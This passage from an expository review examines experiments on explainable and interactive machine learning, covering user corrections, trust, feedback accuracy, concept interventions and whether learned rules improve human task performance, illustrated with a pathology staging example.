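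This step follows Kulesza and colleagues' principle that such systems should always honour the user's feedback. They cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback to a device that seemed to ignore it. They also say that people should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation, undo them easily, and see the effect of each one, however small. EluciDebug has an unlimited undo button, and arrows mark every number that has just gone up or down. Kulesza and colleagues also recommend that explanations be sound (not describing a simpler model than the real one) and complete, without overwhelming the user.

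These principles can conflict. A complete account of a classifier with 10,000 words would overwhelm anyone, so EluciDebug starts with ten. Teso and colleagues found in 2022 that no general method yet satisfied all of the principles. A system also cannot honour all feedback if it checks each revision on validation cases and discards the harmful ones. A hospital that runs these checks should at least tell the pathologist when it has discarded her correction, and why.

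Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. The program had to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with five labelled examples of each and 1,185 unlabelled messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations or word corrections. The table gives averages, with F1 again as the measure of performance.

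| | Labels only | Labels and word corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

When the program used short word lists, correcting the words worked better than giving labels alone. In the labels-only group, the program chose the ten most informative words, while the lists in the word-correction group grew to about 36 words. Length alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, since the researchers had found that automatically chosen lists of up to 50 words did no better than lists of ten.

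When the classifier could use every word, spending half an hour on labelling alone gave better results than dividing the time between labels and word corrections. But this second analysis used only the labels from each group and ignored the corrections, so it compared 182 labels with 47. It doesn't show how well a classifier with all the words *and* the corrections would have done.

Kulesza and colleagues also report that each action in the full program improved F1 about twice as much as an action in the other version (0.34% against 0.16%, with the short lists). But people using the full program took about 17 seconds per action, while those using the other version took about 10 seconds per label (30 minutes divided by 182 labels). Comparing improvement per action therefore overstates the benefit of corrections, and comparing scores after 30 minutes is fairer.

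People who used the full program rated it more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6) and did not report more effort. The experiment measured both the model and users' satisfaction, but it did not score the individual corrections for accuracy, and no group saw explanations without being able to correct them. It also did not plant a shortcut, the situation where corrections should help most. Labelling was unusually quick, because almost anyone can recognise a message about hockey. A pathologist who needs several minutes to label a scan could label far fewer in the time it takes to make a correction.

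### What giving feedback does to the person

Explanations may also change the labels people give. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed annotators an explanation of the model's prediction for each case they were asked to label. The study focuses on the annotators' experience. How they responded to the explanations depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

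*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a thesis that discusses this work, lists benefits of explanations, including richer feedback and better-judged trust. It also lists problems, including mental workload and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. A pathologist who reads "pT3, because the tumour touches fat" may look less carefully for reasons to disagree. The explanation would then have made her label less accurate, and a test that took its correct answers from the same annotators would not reveal the error.

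Showing people a model's faults without letting them respond could have a drawback. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues studied explanations with and without a way to give feedback. They asked, among other things, whether revealing a model's flaws makes people want to fix them. They were interested in how users perceive the model, which concerns satisfaction rather than the model's performance.

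Correcting a system can make people trust it less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Donald Honeycutt and colleagues showed people results that the researchers had prepared by hand and presented as the output of a face detector. One group only judged whether each result was right. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the detector was learning from these corrections, though no model was learning anything. The second group trusted the detector significantly less than the first, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the session.

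Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the effect of correcting a detector from the effect of believing that it learns. They reused the earlier data for two groups and recruited two new ones. All 107 people saw a detector that was right 80% of the time. Telling people that the detector learned from their feedback made no significant difference to anything measured. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the detector had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it easier to remember.

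Their abstract says that giving feedback lowered trust, but the difference was not significant in this expanded experiment. The evidence for a loss of trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 result.

In two further experiments, people reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into computer science and history, and some of them corrected its list of the five most relevant words. Correcting the list had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues explain the contrast with the face-detection results by arguing that people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, but not about whether a face is in the box, so changing the list feels less like fixing a mistake. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of images.

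These results show that users' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring the model, since people saw decline in one task and progress in the other when nothing had changed in either. They don't show whether the feedback would have helped a learner.

### How accurate the corrections are

In active learning, the program decides which cases a person sees and in what order. A run of good explanations at the start might make her careless, and a run of bad ones might make her reject correct explanations. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 713 people.

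Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box around the area a classifier had supposedly used to make its decision. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes. A wrong box covered either a quarter of the face or none of it.

In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were right. The share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the feedback. On average, people's final boxes covered 76%, 76% and 75% of the face in the three groups.

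Pesenti and colleagues found one small effect they could clearly attribute to order. When the box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people who had seen most of the errors early kept less of the wrong box, with a final overlap of 19% compared with 24% in the other groups. The groups' ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were nearly identical.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images. The first session's boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then announced that they were updating the model with everyone's feedback, and all groups saw the same second session. People's final boxes covered 78% of the face in every group, and their agreement with the classifier did not depend on what they had seen before the supposed update. A hospital can easily randomise the order of cases within a session,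 and these results suggest it need not recruit new pathologists after each update.

Pesenti and colleagues describe the quality of the feedback as generally satisfactory. Whether it would improve a model depends on how good the explanations were to begin with. The first experiment's figures allow a rough calculation:

| Box shown | Average share of the face covered at first | After the person's feedback |
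|---|---|---|
| Right (60% of images) | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong (40% of images) | 12.5% | 69% |
| All images | 65% | 76% |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes, but they also moved some of the right ones off the face. With a classifier that was right 60% of the time, average accuracy still rose by 11 points. If people behaved the same way with a better classifier, the gains and losses would cancel out when about 74% of its boxes were right. Above that, their feedback would on average be less accurate than the explanations they were correcting.

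The blur and the six-second limit made the task hard, and a pathologist with more time would presumably do better. The calculation is still a good reason to mix cases with known answers into any correction session, so the hospital can see how often people change something that was right. The fictitious classifier could not learn, so the experiments measured people's trust and the accuracy of their feedback, but not whether a model would have improved.

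### Teaching by narrated demonstration

People can give reasons while they show a learner what to do. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 experienced soccer players to teach a tactic this way. Each player acted out the tactic twice and explained it aloud, wearing a mixed-reality headset that placed virtual teammates and opponents on a real lawn. A model that handles images and language turned the recordings into a program.

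The system had two ways of explaining what it had learned. It displayed the program's decisions as a diagram of steps and arrows, and it had a virtual player perform the tactic while a voice gave the reason for each action. The human player could then mark a faulty step or a place on the field and say what was wrong, and the model revised the program. For example, a player might say that the virtual player should move further to the side to lure the defender away. There was time for at most one round of feedback on the diagram and one on the performance.

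Kim and colleagues measured the program's correctness and completeness before and after this feedback. To measure correctness, players scored the performances against a list of requirements. To measure completeness, players sketched the diagram they had intended, and the score was the share of its steps and arrows that also appeared in the program's diagram. If a sketch had five steps and five arrows, and the program's diagram had four of those steps and three of those arrows, completeness would be 7/10, or 70%.

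| | Average before feedback | Average gain | People in the comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 76.57% | 16.68% | 12 | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 70.28% | 6.87% | 18 | 0.10 |

Only the gain in completeness, not the gain in correctness, is statistically significant. Even the completeness result needs caution, because the players drew their sketches after seeing both versions of the program's diagram, and the revised version may have influenced what they remembered intending. The completeness score also counts only what is missing, so a program can add needless steps without losing points. A quarter of the players found that the diagrams became hard to read as they grew, often because of redundant steps.

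The players did their own scoring and knew which version included their feedback. No group spent the same time on a third demonstration instead of a correction, so the study cannot show that corrections were the best use of that time. It supports the narrower conclusion that people with no programming background can sometimes repair a program by talking about its behaviour.

Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure. In four of these cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never became true, and the system could not identify that condition for the player. Two players wanted the virtual player to run along a curve, which the available commands could not express, just as a rule learner without the predicate `grows_into` cannot use an objection about growth. In two cases, the model interpreted a remark without its context. When one player finished by saying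 "Okay, we can stop here", the model cut the program short.

Despite these failures, 18 of the 20 said that correcting the system was easy. The study measured both satisfaction and the quality of the learned program, and for some players the two clearly did not match. It did not score the accuracy of the feedback separately, but the first demonstrations suggest what makes an explanation useful. Of the ten players whose initial programs scored above 80%, nine had stated the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if the situation developed differently.

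### Correcting concepts by hand

Concept bottleneck models seem well suited to human correction, because people can edit the named concepts from which the model predicts each label. The evidence that correcting concepts improves labels originally came from automated tests, in which a program replaced wrong concepts with the right ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct the concepts instead.

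In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions. They could move a slider for each concept, such as "plaque" or "scale", and watch the model's diagnosis update. In the other study, 104 lay people played Blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Some players had an accurate model and others had a deliberately weaker one, and only half the players had sliders.

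In the skin study and with the weaker Blackjack model, people's changes generally left the concepts as accurate as before or made them more accurate. The models' labels mostly did not improve as a result. The main exception was the weaker Blackjack model, whose advice stayed as good or improved when players changed its concepts. In the skin study, only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Experts who used the sliders reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases and those who didn't in 78.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group. In Blackjack, showing players the concepts improved their decisions compared with giving no explanation (p = 0.042), but using the sliders brought no significant further gain.

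Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its label wrong. Suppose a model adds one point for "tumour–fat contact" and one for "irregular edge", and outputs pT3 if the total is at least one. A scan shows contact and a smooth edge, but the model predicts no contact and an irregular edge. The total is still one, so the label is right by luck. If the pathologist corrects only the edge, the total falls to zero and the label becomes wrong. An automated test that replaces every concept avoids this problem, but a person who changes two or three may not. Furby and colleagues also suspect that their models weighted the concepts differently than people would.

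Many of the changes weren't meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the experts' 93 changes as adjustments, which include moving a slider to see how the model reacts. With the accurate Blackjack model, most changes were adjustments. A system that learns from such changes should ask people to confirm which ones they intend as corrections, so that it doesn't train on their experiments.

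The sliders may have affected trust, but the direction differed between the studies. The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they moved a slider and on 81.8% of the others. Since the model was right on 70% of the images, Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped experts trust it to the right degree. But experts probably moved the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern. In Blackjack, players agreed with the model more often when they had used the sliders, and Furby and colleagues warn that some of this trust was misplaced.

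The two studies come closest to covering all three outcomes, because they measured how accurate the concepts were after people changed them, how accurate the resulting labels were, and what users thought of the explanations. But moving a slider doesn't retrain the model, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the model had learned anything.

Results may be better when the person is the authority on the right answer. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender in which people edited the concepts behind the recommendations, and accuracy improved by 20% to 47%. Readers know which documents are relevant to them, whereas a dermatologist who changes "plaque" to "no plaque" may be mistaken about the image.

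## Testing whether a learner's explanations improve people's understanding and performance

The dermatologists who moved sliders did not teach the model anything, but they could still have learned something from it. Researchers test what people gain from a model's explanations in three ways:

- People predict which label the model will give to new cases (forward simulation).
- People label new cases with the model's output and explanations on the screen.
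- People label new cases on their own, after the model and its explanations have gone.

The three scores can move in different directions. Suppose a model follows the presence rule, which gives the label pT3 to any scan that contains both tumour and fat. A trainee has 100 scans, all with a tumour. In 40 the tumour touches fat, in 20 there is fat elsewhere in the scan, and in 40 there is no fat. The model outputs pT3 for the first 60 and is therefore right on 80. The trainee then reads the rule, which is faithful to the model, and mistakes it for the medical definition. In this invented case, her scores change as follows:

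| Test | Before reading the rule | After reading the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the model's label | 70 | 100 |
| Labels correctly with the model's output | 88 | 80 |
| Labels correctly alone | 85 | 80 |

A trainee can come to understand a model perfectly yet get worse at the task, or perform better without understanding the model any better. For example, a trainee who scores 85 alone can score 95 by copying every label from a model that is right on 95 scans, but the trainee's score drops back to 85 without the model.

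Michie's ultra-strong criterion calls for the last of these tests, because it requires people to perform better after the machine has taught them. For decades, nobody tried to show that a learner met it.

### Learned rules that people can use

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, made the criterion measurable by drawing on the reading tests that schools give children. They define a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the rule briefly, without seeing it again.

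Their first experiment asked what makes a rule readable. Students saw a family tree and the definition of a relation with an uninformative name. For "grandparent", the definition had this form:

```
p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The analysis covered 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog. Each student answered seven questions about each of four relations and had to say what p meant. Some students saw the ordinary words "father" and "mother", while others saw the meaningless labels q1 and q2. The intermediate term p1 means "parent", though the students weren't told this. Without p1, defining "grandparent" takes four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and defining "great-grandparent" takes eight.

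| Relation | Average score (out of 7) of students who named it correctly | Average score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised a relation used it better. This doesn't prove that the name helped them, because a student who understands a rule will find it easier both to name and to apply. However, some students in a pilot study wrote names beside the rules before answering, without being asked.

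The only evidence that the intermediate term itself helped was weak (p = 0.09). It came from the great-grandparent relation, among students who saw meaningless labels and named the relation after answering the questions. A term like reaches_fat, which shortens the contact rule, may therefore help a pathologist mainly because she can tell what it means.

"Ancestor" was the hardest relation, with an overall average of about 4.2 against 6.2 for great-grandparent, although its definition can be much shorter. It is recursive, so the reader has to apply the rule to its own result. It also always came last, when students may have been tired. The students saw the rules again next to the questions, so the experiment tested how well they could read a rule rather than how well they remembered it, which weakens the link to the formal definition of comprehensibility.

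The second experiment was the 2018 demonstration of ultra-strong learning mentioned earlier. Muggleton and colleagues used the grandparent relation and Metagol, an ILP system that can invent intermediate terms. People could not work out the relation from the examples on their own, but they could apply the rule that Metagol had learned.

The difference makes sense for a relational concept, because finding the rule means checking many chains of relations against all the examples, while applying it means checking only one chain. The result shows that people can easily use some concepts that they struggle to discover, once someone states them. But it covers only one concept, which has a short and correct definition, and later experiments had less favorable results for explanations.

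### Rules that make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, allowed for the possibility that a correct explanation does damage. They define the explanatory effect of a learned rule as a difference:

```
explanatory effect = C_ex − C
```

C is people's average accuracy on new cases after studying only a set of examples. C_ex is their accuracy after studying an explanation based on rules a program learned from the same examples. The explanation's effect is C_ex − C, so if C is 60% and C_ex is 75%, the effect is +15 points. A positive effect is beneficial and a negative one is harmful.

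They then proposed two limits on useful rules. The first concerns size. They assume that people learn a rule by searching through the possible ones, and that a group can manage at most n clauses (single rules within a definition). The number of definitions within reach is then

```
B = m^n · p^((1+j)·n)
```

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a template. For the game in their experiment, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each clause multiplies the possibilities by 4·2³, or 32. People who can manage two clauses face 1,024 definitions, and people who can manage four face about a million. A definition with seven clauses lies among 34 billion. Beyond a group's limit, the theory predicts harm, because people pick up part of the rule and act on the fragment.

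The second limit is that an explanation cannot help if following the learned rule takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step of applying a rule and adding up the counts. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square.

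They tested both limits with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Its nine territories lie on three islands and are marked with resource symbols, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise was necessary because explanations had no consistent effect in three earlier trials with the ordinary game. This was probably in part because many adults already played well.

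Participants chose moves in 15 positions, five each that they could win in one, two or three moves. They then practised on nine positions and learned the right answer to each. Half the participants also received words and pictures explaining why the right move was right and the other wrong, based on rules that an ILP program had learned. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 positions. Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to average, 29 in each group. In the rules below, a "pair" is two territories in a possible winning set whose third territory is free.

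| Position | Learned rule, in words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No significant difference between the groups |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | The explained group did better than the other (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, and after the opponent has blocked it, reach a position you can win in two | The explained group did worse than before (p = 0.005) |

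This pattern fits the theory. People would follow the one-move rule even without being shown it. The two-move rule is short, and people who use it don't have to imagine the opponent's replies. The three-move rule has seven clauses when the program writes it out in full.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the summary of the experiment suggests. By the definition above, an explanation is harmful if people who receive it do worse than people who don't, but the reported p-value for the three-move positions is for a drop in performance within the explained group, not a difference between the groups. Ai and colleagues also estimated the limit on size from the same participants, based on how much of the rule they could write down afterwards. A stronger test would measure a group's limit on one game and use it to predict harm on another. An attempt to repeat the experiment with students ended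 with seven people in one group and two in the other, too few to draw a conclusion.

Even so, the result suggests that an accurate rule can do harm. The contact rule for pT3, with its four conditions, is probably safe. But if a rule also covered every exception, a trainee might remember the exceptions and forget the contact.

### Teaching the parts first

If a long rule overwhelms people, a teacher can introduce its parts one at a time. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with sorting. Participants had to arrange pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. In the simpler task, merging, they had to combine two ordered rows into one. In the sorting task, they started with a jumbled row of six to ten pieces.

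Learning to merge first might make sorting easier to learn, as it does for an ILP program. If the program has already learned to merge, it needs three clauses and eight predicates to define sorting. Without merging, it needs five clauses and six predicates. The size of the search is roughly the number of predicates raised to the power of the number of clauses, so learning to merge first reduces the search for a definition of sorting from 6⁵ (7,776) to 8³ (512). Ai and colleagues predicted that people would benefit in the same way.

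The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging derived from the program's rules, and the others saw only whether their answers were right. Everyone took the sorting test at the end.

People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference to merging or sorting, and they did not add to the benefit of learning merging first. Ai and colleagues had expected no difference for merging, because the learned rule takes no less effort than the obvious way to merge.

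Timing may explain part of the effect of lesson order. The sorting test always came last, so people who learned sorting first had the merging lesson between their sorting practice and the test, while the others took the test just after practising. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that people remember recent material better. A second sorting test a few days later would help separate the effect of recency from the benefit of knowing how to merge.

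They also examined how people sorted, by matching each person's comparisons to those of 24 computer programs. In each group, one strategy gained ground between practice and test:

| Order of lessons | Explanations | Strategy that spread | People using it in practice | People using it in the test | Average score with it (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first | Yes | Quick sort: split the row into lighter and heavier pieces around one of them | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.834 |
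| Merging first | No | Merge sort: build short ordered rows and merge them | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.872 |
| Sorting first | Yes | Dictionary sort: find each piece's place by repeated halving | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.885 |
| Sorting first | No | Insertion sort: place each piece among those already in order | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 0.877 |

People with little or no programming experience arrived at methods resembling merge sort and quick sort. Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations, combined with the right order, led people to an efficient strategy that also produced better answers. The table only modestly supports this conclusion. The group with neither the explanations nor that order also changed its strategy, and scored slightly higher with its new method than the group with both. Ai and colleagues also chose which strategy to report for each group after seeing which had changed most.

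This suggests teaching a trainee pathologist what counts as contact between tissues before teaching her the pT3 rule. It doesn't show that she needs the machine's explanation of contact in addition to practice with feedback.

### Empty explanations and anticipated mistakes

Some explanations fail because they contain nothing to learn. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with what psychologists call placebic ones, which sound like reasons but add no information. The task was to choose the age at which someone should start drawing a US state pension, given facts such as marital status and lifespan. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The useful explanation was that the person will live long, so waiting pays off through higher monthly payments.

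The experiment had 189 participants, 63 in each of three groups. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer to each, with a useful explanation, an empty one or none, depending on their group. They then worked through ten more scenarios without explanations, which tested what they could do alone.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
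|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |

Useful explanations clearly beat empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was statistically significant when measured by the bonus participants earned (p = 0.036), but not when measured by error (p = 0.073). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so participants earned nothing whether they missed by four years or eight. The comparison with no explanation is therefore only suggestive, and the summary's claim that useful explanations significantly outperformed both alternatives is too strong for the error score.

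Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed any of this, because the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice, and the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the program that gave them. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice, so a satisfaction survey partly measures how well people think they did. Shymanski and colleagues note that their participants were novices and that experts' ratings may be more informative.

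An explanation can contain useful information without addressing a person's misconception. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had a system predict the choice a person was likely to make and explain how the AI's choice differed from it. In an experiment with 628 people, these contrastive explanations improved people's ability to decide on their own more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and they did not reduce the accuracy of decisions made with the AI's help.

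This method contrasts two answers to the same case, whereas a near miss contrasts two cases. For Scan B, a system might predict that a trainee will answer pT3 because she sees both tumour and fat. It would then explain that the answer is "not pT3" because there is muscle between them. The method depends on predicting her reasoning correctly. If she was instead unsure whether the pale area was fat, the explanation would correct a mistake she had not made.

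Experts are harder to teach, because the machine has to know something they don't. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic concepts, and kept the concepts that seemed new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions chosen to illustrate the concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on the new positions they were given afterwards.

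The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. It still extends the evidence to concepts that had no names and were taught through examples instead of written rules. Its check with a second network is also worth copying, because there is little reason to show a grandmaster examples from which another program can't learn the concept.

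### Incorrect explanations and predicting the model

The explanations in the Island Game and the pension task were true, but post-hoc explanations of neural networks are often only partly faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much error in an explanation people can tolerate when they try to predict what a model will do.

In one experiment, 200 people saw wavy lines with one stretch highlighted, like an attribution map for a curve. A simulated AI labelled a line A if a certain stretch contained an added peak and B if it contained an added valley. Random bumps of similar size made the relevant stretch hard to find without help. The highlight covered all of the relevant stretch for one group, and was shifted to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the other three. People made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

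| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions in the test | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. During practice, only the group with fully correct explanations did clearly better than that. On the test, the group with 85% correct explanations also did better than guessing, with accuracy between roughly 57% and 68% based on the average and spread that Baer and colleagues report. They could not establish whether people's performance really fell when the correctness of explanations dropped from 100% to 85%. It did fall between 85% and 70%, but lowering correctness further to 55% made no meaningful difference. People seem hardly able to use explanations below some level of correctness.

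Even with correct explanations, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels, and many others stayed near chance. A highlight shows which part of the input the model used but not which feature of that part mattered, so people still had to work out that peaks and valleys were important. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could state the rule. Some of the others may have had trouble putting it into words, and some may have learned to respond to the right shapes without knowing it.

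People judged their own understanding poorly. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell only from 59% with fully correct explanations to 37% with the worst ones, although accuracy in that last group was close to guessing.

Every group had some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a badly placed highlight is worse than none. A study by Spitzer and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues cite, suggests that incorrect explanations can do lasting harm. People classified buildings by architectural style, and incorrect written explanations reduced their accuracy both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. A pathologist could likewise keep relying on a wrong reason she learned from a model after the hospital has replaced it.

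### What an average near zero can hide

The overall record of AI assistance looks discouraging beside these experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. People working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this shortfall. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations improve decisions more than the AI's answer alone, and found no effect.

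These averages are compatible with large effects in particular cases. In the pension experiment, useful explanations reduced the average error by about four months compared with no explanation, while empty ones increased it by about two. If a reviewer combined both kinds into one category, the average error would be 2.79 years, compared with 2.87 for people who had no explanation, a benefit of about one month.

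The Island Game would produce the same result within a single experiment. If a set of rules raised accuracy by 20 points on two-move wins, lowered it by 20 on three-move wins and didn't change it on one-move wins, the average change would be zero. A teacher who explained only the two-move wins could still raise accuracy on them by 20 points.

Explanations sometimes also have little room to improve accuracy. If people reach 92% with the AI's labels alone, and would reach 95% with perfect judgement about when to trust it, the best possible explanation can add only three percentage points. The meta-analyses mostly cover decisions made with the AI's help. Someone who learns a lot from an explanation but already follows the AI's advice may show no improvement until they decide without the AI. The benefit of Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations, for example, appeared in people's independent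 decisions.

When researchers run many small experiments and divide the results by task and type of explanation, some combinations will look impressive by chance, so a disappointing average doesn't always mean that one of the explanations worked. The two-move result, with 29 people in each group, needs repeating. To find out whether trainees learn anything from the pT3 rule, a hospital should decide in advance which explanation it expects to help with which scans. It should compare trainees who see the rule with others who see only the labels, and test both groups again after the model has been switched off.
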